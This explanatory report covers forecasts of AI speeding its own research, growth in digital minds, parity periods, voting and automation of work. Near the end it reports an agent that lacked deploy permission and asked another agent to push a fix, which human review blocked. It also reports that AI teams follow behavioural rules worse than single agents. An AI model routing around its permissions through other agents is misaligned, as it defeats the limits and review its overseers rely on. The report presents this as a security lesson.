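The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to METR's estimate within a week, calculating that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is close to what METR's figures imply (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In forecasts the group had published less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of its model, Daniel Kokotajlo's.

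On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts using six methods. Several of the methods depend on "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The table gives each method's forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
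| Extend the trend in how far AI has automated Anthropic's research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in extra speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of the loop, if software alone can sustain it | some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the group's forecasters settled on 2027 as the likely year and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them, Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

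The agreement between the six methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic, either directly or through METR, and one error could move several dates. The February 2027 date comes from runs that were very unlikely under the old model. That model has just failed, for reasons that are still unsettled, so it may not be reliable in its most extreme cases. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the predicted date later. The simpler methods don't rely on these extreme cases, but they assume that a trend of about a year will continue for another year.

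In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75% as more data came in, and by August 2026 they put it between 70% and 90%.

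The results behind the average varied widely. In the scenario, AI would solve 85% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation rose more slowly than predicted. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

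In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that AI's contribution to software research was behind the scenario's schedule. By November Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of it. Better measurement may explain part of this reversal, because METR had seen internal data that earlier estimates lacked. The forecasters overestimated the pace of 2025 and then badly underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026, so they don't always predict too fast a pace.

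### Whether compute will slow the loop

The main argument against a fast software loop is that research needs chips as well as researchers, because an idea for a better training method is of little use until it has been tested. If a company had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of the researchers would be waiting for their experiments to run.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this argument to challenge METR's 80% figure. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute that trains new models, but the compute that runs experiments is a separate resource. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Tripling both would triple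 software progress, but if research compute stayed fixed, labour would have to rise more than sevenfold to do the same. After allowing for the extra research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

The loop is much weaker under the same formula. Suppose research compute is fixed and doubling software quality doubles only the amount of labour. Research then speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, instead of 2. With *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 22% more time than the last, instead of 11% less. The loop accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8, well above Davidson's median but within his range.

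People who expect a fast loop reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an efficiency gain lets researchers train a model of the same quality with half the compute, they can run twice as many such experiments on the same chips. This effectively doubles research compute, so the original calculation holds. AI researchers with good judgement could also get more from each experiment by choosing it better, running it at a smaller scale and stopping it early when it fails. The disagreement depends largely on how well small experiments predict what works in the largest models. Some improvements may show their value only at full scale, where chips are scarcest.

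METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early halt, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. It is weaker evidence that AI could keep accelerating its own improvement through software alone, because on Tadepalli's account Anthropic's research compute was growing throughout the period. If that growth is essential, the pace of improvement depends on chip factories and power plants, and on how long AI still needs people to build and run them.

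Both sides can cite *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Better software can therefore advance the frontier without ever larger training runs, as the loop requires. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true if companies find better algorithms by running a great many experiments, which use compute.

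Kaplan's account also affects Cotra's calculation. If software had been supplying 80% of the growth in effective compute instead of half, doubling that growth would require software progress to be only 2.25 times as fast, rather than 3 times. Researchers would then need less help from AI to produce both the acceleration METR measured and the next doubling.

Diminishing returns to research could slow the loop even if compute didn't. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so AI has to multiply their work by a growing factor just to keep progress at its new pace. The last year shows only that AI's contribution has grown fast enough so far. Lifland and colleagues report that Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but suspect that such estimates are too high. A constant bias wouldn't explain the rise, but growing enthusiasm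 could exaggerate it.

### Slowing the loop on purpose

How fast the loop runs also depends on what companies and governments decide. The August forecasts assumed that developers would go as fast as technically feasible, and the November ones assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. By late 2026, several people in the industry were asking for such a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A fixed wait affects a fast loop most, because the wait stays the same length while the research between waits gets shorter. With *r* = 1.2 and a first doubling of three months, a hundredfold gain takes 15 months. Six waits of 75 days would extend that to about 30 months,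 assuming that every doubling counts as a much stronger model and that research stops during the wait. In practice, researchers could keep working with the older model, so the delay would be shorter.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss is easy to measure, but it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, or to use the wait to look for better training methods.

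Developers could also evade a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They still think the limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a wider set of rules. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, restricting research compute would slow the loop more directly.

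The AI Futures Project wants to go further than Amodei. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, it favours an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its developers intend. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself. A pause in one country might give others time to catch up, which is one reason to want an agreement between governments.

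Any of these rules would require outsiders to know how fast the loop is running. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. The company said in a filing for investors that it might be about to meet this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company.

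### Fast research and the length of parity

A fast loop would shorten the parity period on any measure that closely tracks software quality. Suppose AI already does nearly all AI research but contributes only a tenth as much as people do to some other kind of mental work. If that contribution grew in proportion to software quality, crossing the parity band from 1:10 to 10:1 would require a hundredfold gain in quality. If the first doubling took three months, the crossing would take between 9 and 34 months for the values of *r* in the table, so even a loop that was gradually slowing would produce a parity period of about three years. A parity period lasting decades would require a much slower start, a much lower *r* or a deliberate limit.

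Parity within AI research might last somewhat longer than these figures suggest. While people still do much of the research, doubling the AI systems' work less than doubles the total, so the feedback loop is weaker at first. It reaches full strength only when people contribute little, so progress would speed up just as parity was ending.

Other measures of parity will not necessarily change as fast as software quality. AI research takes place inside a few companies that own their computers, choose their own tools and can test new methods immediately. Most other organisations may adopt AI more slowly because they have customers, regulators and long-standing ways of working, and much of their work is physical. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it may exaggerate how quickly AI is improving at work with unclear goals.

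The two speeds were already visible in 2025. *AI 2027* had predicted that assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find many users while specialised coding agents began to change programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge that both predictions came true. Use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, grew more than tenfold in three months, and it was soon earning over $500 million a year on an annualised basis. Few people adopted the errand assistants, which used similar models.

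If AI research keeps advancing faster than adoption, daily life could change little for years while AI becomes far more capable than humans. People outside AI companies would notice late, because the companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else can try them. An employer that took five years to adopt AI might never use a system roughly as good as its staff, because the systems on sale by then would be far better.

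## How fast the number of digital minds could overtake the number of humans

The human population grows by less than 1% a year, and a new person needs about two decades of care and schooling before starting work. An AI company can start another copy of a trained system as soon as it has a free chip, and the copy already has everything the original learned in training. Better software makes AI systems more capable and also lets the same chips run more of them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that population changes that would take humans centuries could therefore happen within a fraction of one lifetime.

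### What limits the number of copies

Copying software costs almost nothing, so the number of AI systems that can run at once depends mainly on compute:

number running = compute available ÷ (compute needed to think at human speed × speed relative to a human)

The number of digital minds rises when companies install more chips or faster ones, and when better software reduces the compute each system needs. Running each system faster reduces the number that the same chips can support. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind with humanlike abilities might think thousands of times faster than a person. But doubling its speed takes roughly twice the hardware, and more than that near the limits of the technology. The same chips could run a thousand systems at human speed or one system a thousand times faster, with about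 the same total amount of thinking done in a year.

### Cognitive parity

A measure based on work avoids this problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines AI research effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much as all the AI systems in use. AI reaches cognitive parity with humans when it contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. Cotra's test for parity instead compares how much output would fall without the humans with how much it would fall without the AI systems.

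MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued up to parity and beyond. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. They get the 25-fold figure by multiplying the yearly growth in compute available for running models (about 2.5-fold) by the yearly fall in the cost of running a model of given ability (about tenfold). As an example of falling costs, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) from GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and just over two years later a better model cost about $0.04 per million.

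Suppose AI systems were doing the work of 100,000 expert researchers, while there were about ten million human researchers. If the AI systems' research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would match that of the human researchers in 1.4 years. About two years later, it would equal the work of eight billion researchers, one for every person alive.

The formula for the length of a parity period works for any band. If the ratio of AI to humans grows by a factor *G* each year, going from 1:*k* to *k*:1 takes

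2 ln *k* / ln *G* years.

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years from 1:10 to 10:1 | Years from 1:2 to 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends of early 2025 continue | 25-fold | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case | 5-fold | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| More compute, no gain in efficiency | 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 1.5 |

Growth in the number of humans hardly affects these figures. If the number of human researchers grew by 4% a year, the 1.4-year period would lengthen by about a week. The time depends on the width of the band only through the logarithm of *k*, so widening the band from 1:10–10:1 to 1:100–100:1 only doubles the time.

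In the conservative case, AI reaches parity only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and the research feedback loop never takes off. Each year after that, the compute for running models doubles and efficiency improves 2.5-fold. A parity period of about three years therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

The figure of 25 may still be too high. Part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips, which are already counted in the growth in compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite scaling results suggesting that halving the cost of running a language model takes four times as much effective training compute. They estimate that effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, so running costs would fall only about 3.2-fold a year. AI research effort would then grow eightfold a year, and the parity period would last 2.2 years.

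However, the figure of 25 leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Including them would raise it to 75 and shorten the period to about 13 months. The figure is also based on the assumption that companies use every gain to run more researchers of the same quality, though smarter ones might achieve more.

### Chips, electricity and demand

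The largest uncertainty in counting digital minds is how much compute each one needs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 operations a second. In its moderate scenario for chip production, all the world's AI chips running at full capacity could support about 600 million such minds in 2030, 7 billion in 2035 and 32 billion in 2050.

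Shiller thinks digital minds would most plausibly get between 0.001% and 0.1% of those chips. Even the top of that range would support only about 7 million human-sized minds in 2035. But if a digital mind needed no more compute than Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023, the same 0.1% would support about 5 billion.

Electricity would also limit how many human-sized minds today's chips could run. Shiller calculates that 1% of the world's electricity could power about 10^23 operations a second, enough to run 100 million such minds. Eight billion would need 80% of the world's electricity, not counting cooling. But chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, and at that rate the share would fall from 80% to 1% in 13 years. Better software could shorten that time. Electricity therefore seems more likely to delay growth in the number of digital minds than to limit it permanently.

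Shiller expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than chips will, and made a separate forecast based on how people might use them. The forecast includes AI systems that look like minds because they have traits such as stable goals, a personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they have experiences.

| Year | Median forecast | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million |
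| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion |
| 2045 | 874 million | 8.0 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12.1 billion |

In the median forecast, humans still far outnumber digital minds in 2050. The number of digital minds grows by only about 9% a year between 2045 and 2050, and at that pace, going from one for every ten humans to ten for every human would take more than fifty years. Growth slows because most of them are companions, assistants and game characters, and each person wants only a limited number of those. The mean forecast is much higher because of unlikely scenarios in which companies run huge numbers of artificial employees or simulated people, uses that have no obvious limit.

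The slow forecast has two weaknesses. Shiller didn't try to model how much the economy would change if AI could do most human work, although such AI could arrive well before 2050. The forecast also leaves out AI systems that reproduce on their own initiative.

The number of digital minds is also a poor guide to how active they are. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend would be active for six hours a week, while a virtual researcher would run continuously at ten times human speed. One researcher would then do as much thinking as 280 friends. Humans could therefore outnumber AI systems for decades and still do only a small part of the thinking.

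### Whether any of them would have experiences

An AI population could grow this fast without any of the systems having experiences. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that some theories of consciousness rule out digital minds, for example by limiting experience to living things. Other theories allow them, and many don't settle the question. A 2023 expert report found that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested a 5–10% probability that the language models of that time were conscious, and a probability of at least 25% for systems built within the following decade.

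Even if digital minds are possible, useful AI systems may not be conscious. Mogensen and colleagues allow that conscious designs might have little commercial value and remain curiosities. AI could then far exceed humans in research effort while digital minds' total capacity for welfare stayed close to zero.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) contains the most detailed forecasts of that welfare capacity. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad told participants to count only digital minds with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human.

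The median participant gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% probability that someone will eventually create one. The median probabilities by date were:

| By | Probability that a digital mind exists |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The probability for 2100 is well short of certainty partly because some participants thought a catastrophe might come first. Participants thought the first digital mind would most likely be a machine learning system, although they considered a brain simulation more likely to be capable of experience in principle.

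Caviola and Saad recruited largely through networks of people who already worked on digital minds or AI, and they warn that the sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The choice of experts matters a lot to the results. The median answer for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

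### From the first digital mind to a trillion humans' worth

Caviola and Saad then asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how many years would pass before all digital minds together had the welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

| Welfare capacity matched | Median years | Mean years, without "never" | Yearly growth between the medians |
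|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 13 | |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33 | 1,000-fold |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89 | 10-fold |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 498 | 4-fold |

The median estimates for when digital minds will match the welfare capacity of a billion humans and of a trillion humans are five years apart. That thousandfold increase implies roughly fourfold growth each year. At that rate, with eight billion people alive, digital minds would reach a tenth of humanity's welfare capacity shortly before the end of the fifth year, match it midway through the seventh, and have ten times as much early in the ninth. This period of rough parity would last about 3.3 years.

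However, medians from separate questions don't strictly combine in this way. For example, if three participants expected the two thresholds after 1 and 10 years, 5 and 6 years, and 20 and 200 years respectively, the median times would be 5 and 10 years, as in the survey, but the median wait between the thresholds would be nine years. The means are even less reliable here because a few participants expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years. The same calculation using the means would give a parity period of about 270 years.

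Participants who expected fast growth argued that a company with enough compute for one digital mind would probably have enough for many, since it could run copies on the chips it had used for training. This would explain the enormous growth in the second year. Participants also described ways growth could stop. In one scenario, companies unknowingly create a million digital minds within five years, then stop when they discover what they have done. The total reaches the equivalent of a billion humans only centuries later.

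The trillion figure looks difficult to reach on hardware alone. At 10^15 operations a second each, a trillion human-sized minds would need 10^27 operations a second. That is twice the capacity of all the world's AI chips in 2040 in Shiller's most optimistic scenario, and about thirty times their capacity in 2050 in the moderate one. Reaching the equivalent of a trillion humans by mid-century would probably require software that needs much less compute per mind, or minds that can each feel far more than a human.

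The speed estimates also assume that digital minds arrive by 2040, which the median participant thought only 40% likely. If digital minds then have about a 50% chance of matching a billion humans within five years, the chance of both is about 20%.

### Different kinds of takeoff

Caviola and Saad also classify the ways the total welfare capacity of digital minds could grow, which they call digital minds takeoffs. They distinguish takeoffs by speed, timing, altitude, progression and distribution.

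A takeoff might count as fast if digital minds matched the welfare capacity of ten billion humans within a decade of the first digital mind's creation. The survey's medians imply that this would take between six and seven years. A takeoff might count as early if it began by 2034. A later takeoff would begin with more compute and more efficient software, so the digital population could be larger at first and grow faster.

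Altitude is the level that digital minds' total welfare capacity reaches within fifty years. A low altitude is roughly the capacity of ten billion humans, and a high altitude is at least that of a hundred billion. In a low-altitude takeoff, parity could last for generations even if the initial growth was very fast, because digital minds and humans would still have roughly equal capacity when growth stopped. A cap on the number of digital minds, or a lack of demand for more, could keep the altitude low.

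Progression can be gradual or discontinuous. If a company updated a model used by a billion people, and the new version could have experiences while the old one couldn't, the total welfare capacity of digital minds might rise from zero to more than humanity's in a day, with no period of parity. Distribution describes whether all digital minds follow the same path. If several companies created different kinds at different times, one kind might pass humans in welfare capacity while another was still rare. A single total would not show this difference, and one policy might not suit both kinds.

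### How to count copies

Comparing the numbers of digital minds and humans requires a rule for what counts as one individual. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several answers for language models. The individual could be the model itself, the abstract function defined by its design and trained weights. It could be a physical instance, a particular piece of hardware running the model, but one conversation can pass between many machines, and one chip can handle many conversations at once. It could be a virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, wherever the computing happens. Or it could be the whole thread of a conversation, even if the company switches models partway through. The paper favours virtual instances, while the philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these answers.

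Suppose a company runs two models on 10,000 chips. It is handling a million conversations, and each of them uses both models.

| What counts as one individual | Number |
|---|---|
| Model | 2 |
| Physical instance | 10,000 |
| Thread | 1 million |
| Virtual instance | 2 million |

If the numbers of models, physical instances and virtual instances all grew at the same rate, the choice of which to count would change when parity arrived but not how long it lasted. At 25-fold growth a year, counting virtual instances would bring parity about 20 months earlier than counting physical ones. But the number of models needn't grow when a company buys more chips, so it might never exceed the number of humans, however many copies were running.

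Welfare capacity depends less than a headcount does on where one individual ends and another begins. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal, and that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. On these assumptions, a million identical copies matter as much as a million different minds that feel the same amount, and running a mind faster gives it more experience per year. If identical copies instead share a single experience, the total would be far lower.

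### One person, one vote

To hold elections, societies would have to decide how to count copies. Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and gives the vote to 100,000 digital minds. If the number of digital minds grew 25-fold a year, they would be the majority in just over two years, before many governments had finished a term. At the fourfold rate from the survey, it would take about five years. Shulman and Bostrom argue that democratic principles would entitle such a majority to political control, including over taxes, welfare payments and property law.

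A basic income would come under strain even before that. If every digital mind received the same payment as a human, rapid copying would force the payment down until humans couldn't live on it.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds could outweigh humans: individually, by getting more wellbeing from the same resources, or as a group, by being more numerous. The distinction matters for deciding who should receive a scarce resource. Under one person, one vote, however, digital minds would only need to be more numerous to outvote humans.

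Digital minds could also take over elections without wanting power. A rich candidate could pay for millions of minds that reliably supported the candidate's party. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once this is possible, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They suggest limiting reproduction by quota, or requiring anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money for its needs. They think people would accept similar rules for humans if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes.

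Another proposal is to make creators share their votes with their copies. If a citizen made 999 copies, the citizen and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote, so the citizen would gain no extra voting power by copying. But a copy that came to disagree with its creator would still have only a thousandth of a vote. The rule would also need an addition for companies, which can create minds but have no vote to share.

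Shulman and Bostrom also consider letting digital minds become a large majority but designing most of them to uphold human rights and property. Humans would then depend on the voters they had created to hold those values and pass them on to their successors. Shulman and Bostrom think this could be defensible, but recognise that engineering someone's preferences to secure their consent may be wrong in itself.

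Humans could also refuse to give digital minds the vote. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited in the first decade after digital minds appear. On the survey's median timings, digital minds would have far more welfare capacity than humans by the end of that decade. If humans did refuse, they would still decide every election, even though most of those with a stake in the result could not vote.

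## Why better performance and direct machine-to-machine links could replace people quickly

An organisation can replace its staff with AI long before anyone settles whether AI systems have experiences or should vote. While AI is slow or unreliable, keeping a person in the process adds little delay and catches mistakes. Once AI does everything else in minutes, that person accounts for most of the delay. People could therefore keep their roles for years as AI improves, then lose them quickly.

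### The last human step

Suppose a process used to take people 100 days. AI takes over part of it and does that part *s* times faster, while people keep a share *h* of the original time and work at their old pace. The speed of the whole process rises by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Under Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel processors, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. If people keep 10% of a 100-day process and AI does the rest 100 times faster, the human work takes 10 days and the AI's work takes 0.9 days, so the whole process is about 9 times as fast as before.

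| Share left to people | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

When AI is 100 times faster than people, removing the last percentage point of human work adds as much speed as removing the first 99. The faster the AI, the more speed is gained by removing the remaining human work. While people keep 10% of the work, switching from the slowest AI in the table to the fastest less than doubles the overall speed. Removing those people roughly doubles the speed with the slowest AI and multiplies it by about 100 with the fastest.

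The last step saves much less time when measured in days. Automating the last 1% of the work saves one day, compared with 89 days for the first 90%. The last step therefore matters most when the work repeats, as in research or software development, or when the first to finish wins. It matters less for a one-off job such as building a house, where the customer might not pay much to save a day.

*AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that nobody knows what share of knowledge work has to stay human, although that share limits how much AI can speed the work up. If a quarter has to stay human, no AI can make the work more than four times as fast. In Liang's (2026) simplified mathematical model, human effort grows in proportion to the size of a task as long as some of its decisions are too unfamiliar for the AI. Human effort drops to a fixed amount only when no such decisions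 are left, rather than shrinking smoothly towards zero. A better AI reduces the effort each task needs but doesn't change that pattern.

People could still account for most of the time a process takes shortly before they become unnecessary. If AI is 100 times faster and people keep 10% of the original work, they account for 92% of the time. Human and machine time are equal only when people keep about 1%. If parity means any ratio from 1:10 to 10:1, parity in work done lasts until the human share of the work falls to about 9%, which is exactly where parity in time spent begins. A manager who measured only time would think AI was just becoming important when it was already doing ten times as much work as people.

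The formula leaves out that a person can supervise several agents at once, but this doesn't remove the limit. Danjou, in *The human is the new bottleneck*, notes that researchers studied the problem twenty years ago for people controlling several drones. Suppose each agent works for an hour and then needs five minutes of a person's attention. One person can keep 13 agents busy. If the agents become ten times faster, each needs attention after six minutes of work, and one person can keep only about two busy. The person answers 12 questions an hour in both cases, so the faster agents don't get more work done.

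### How agents work without people in between

Most office software displays information on a screen for a person to read and act on. An AI agent can skip the screen and exchange data with another program through a protocol, an agreed format for requests and replies. The widely used Model Context Protocol, for example, connects AI models to tools and data. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used it in *Aligning AI Teams* to build a system in which agents assign tasks and message one another. A new message wakes an idle agent, which does the work, saves the result in a shared folder and moves on to the next message without waiting for meetings or office hours.

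Agents can also share what they are told. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed two Anthropic employees about Claude Tag, an agent that works in a team's chat channels. If one person tells it how to handle a kind of problem, it remembers the instruction for the whole team. It can also watch a channel for bug reports and write a fix for each without anyone starting the task. By July 2026 it was producing 65% of the product engineering team's code changes.

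Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* describes a software development lifecycle (SDLC) in which every approved document automatically starts the next stage. An approved statement of purpose leads to a specification, then a plan, then code. People check the work between stages but no longer start each one. If they stopped checking, the process could run from beginning to end without them.

Direct links can also let AI agents get around limits that people have set. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes one case in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. An Anthropic agent could diagnose failures but had no permission to deploy repairs. After a model upgrade, it messaged another agent that could write code and asked it to push the fix. Human review stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to cover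 which other agents it can reach. He recommends that agents talk to each other in the same channels as people, where their messages are easier to monitor.

### Firms without employees

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines companies in which AI systems do every job, including management. He assumes AI that can do almost anything a human can, and was only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

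Such a company could copy its best AI engineer, or a whole team that had worked well together, and give each copy of the team a different project. Management would change even more. The head of Google can't follow the work of 200,000 employees, but an AI chief executive could run as many copies of itself as the company had chips for. Patel imagines these copies replacing 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every software change and answering every customer.

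The copies would then send what they had learned back to a central model. They might do this by writing summaries, exchanging the internal numerical representations that a neural network computes with, or changing the model's weights directly. Patel expects almost no miscommunication in such a firm. A successful AI firm could also copy its entire organisation into a new industry, which a human company can't do because much of what it knows is in its employees' heads.

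If Patel is right, AI teams could replace people much faster than departments can hire and train them. Once an AI team worked well in one office, the company could install it in every similar office as soon as it had the computing power. But Patel thinks the market would limit these firms, because a very large company could drift away from what customers want without noticing. He also expects owners to find it harder to control AI managers who know far more about the business than they do.

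*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies, describes a slower change. People automate one routine after another, then the management of those routines. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 but are "mostly gimmicks". Human managers largely disappear over the following years, and many firms keep people for physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. Like Patel's essay, it describes a possibility and provides no evidence of how quickly real companies would change.

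### Share trading as a precedent

Share trading has already moved from people to machines. In 1975, when the US Congress called for a national market system, exchanges with manual trading floors dominated share trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that shares listed on Nasdaq had traded in a highly automated way for more than a decade. But people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange still handled most trading in its listed shares until October 2006.

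A rule had helped protect the NYSE's trading floor by requiring other markets to respect the prices quoted there, even though a trader had to wait for a person to respond. In 2005 the SEC adopted rules that ended this protection for manual quotes, and the NYSE began to offer fully automated access the next year.

| NYSE-listed shares | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trading volume handled by the NYSE | 79.1% | 25.1% |
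| NYSE's average time to execute a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades a day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average shares per trade, all markets | 724 | 268 |

By 2009 these shares traded more than 900 times a second on average during the trading day, too fast for people to have handled each trade. The fall from 79% to 25% is only an indirect measure of the decline in human work, because the NYSE had also automated and had lost business to other automated markets. Still, the floor kept its central role through decades of computerisation, then lost it within about four years. The rule protected the floor, which delayed the change and probably made it more abrupt.

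By 2010, high-frequency trading firms, whose computers can place and cancel orders in a fraction of a second, typically accounted for at least half of all US share trading, although estimates varied. They had largely replaced the floor specialists, who had a duty to help keep trading orderly. People kept jobs further from the trade itself, such as designing the strategies, choosing long-term investments and supervising the markets. The high-frequency firms also usually left direct dealing with customers to others.

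The SEC asked in January 2010 whether the new firms would keep trading in times of stress, since most had no obligation to. In the Flash Crash that May, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Congressional Research Service's 2014 report on high-frequency trading also covers later "mini-flash crashes". Trading did not return to the manual floor despite these problems. However, share trading is unusually easy to automate, because every share of a given company is identical and a trade is just a price and a quantity.

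### How well teams of agents work

Patel's firms would need large numbers of agents to work well together, and results so far are very uneven. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same computing budget. The best result was on financial analysis, where a team whose agents worked on separate parts under a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, a team of independent agents scored 70% lower than a single agent.

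Part of the problem is that agents lose details when they condense what they know into messages, while a single agent keeps everything in one place. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse when one agent could already complete more than about 45% of a task. Teams without a central check amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work. Patel's direct exchange of internal representations might reduce the loss of detail, but it wouldn't by itself stop errors from spreading.

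Teams of AI agents can also pursue the wrong goal more effectively than single agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams acting as a consultancy or a software company. The teams did better on business goals but worse at following the rules of behaviour their models had learned.

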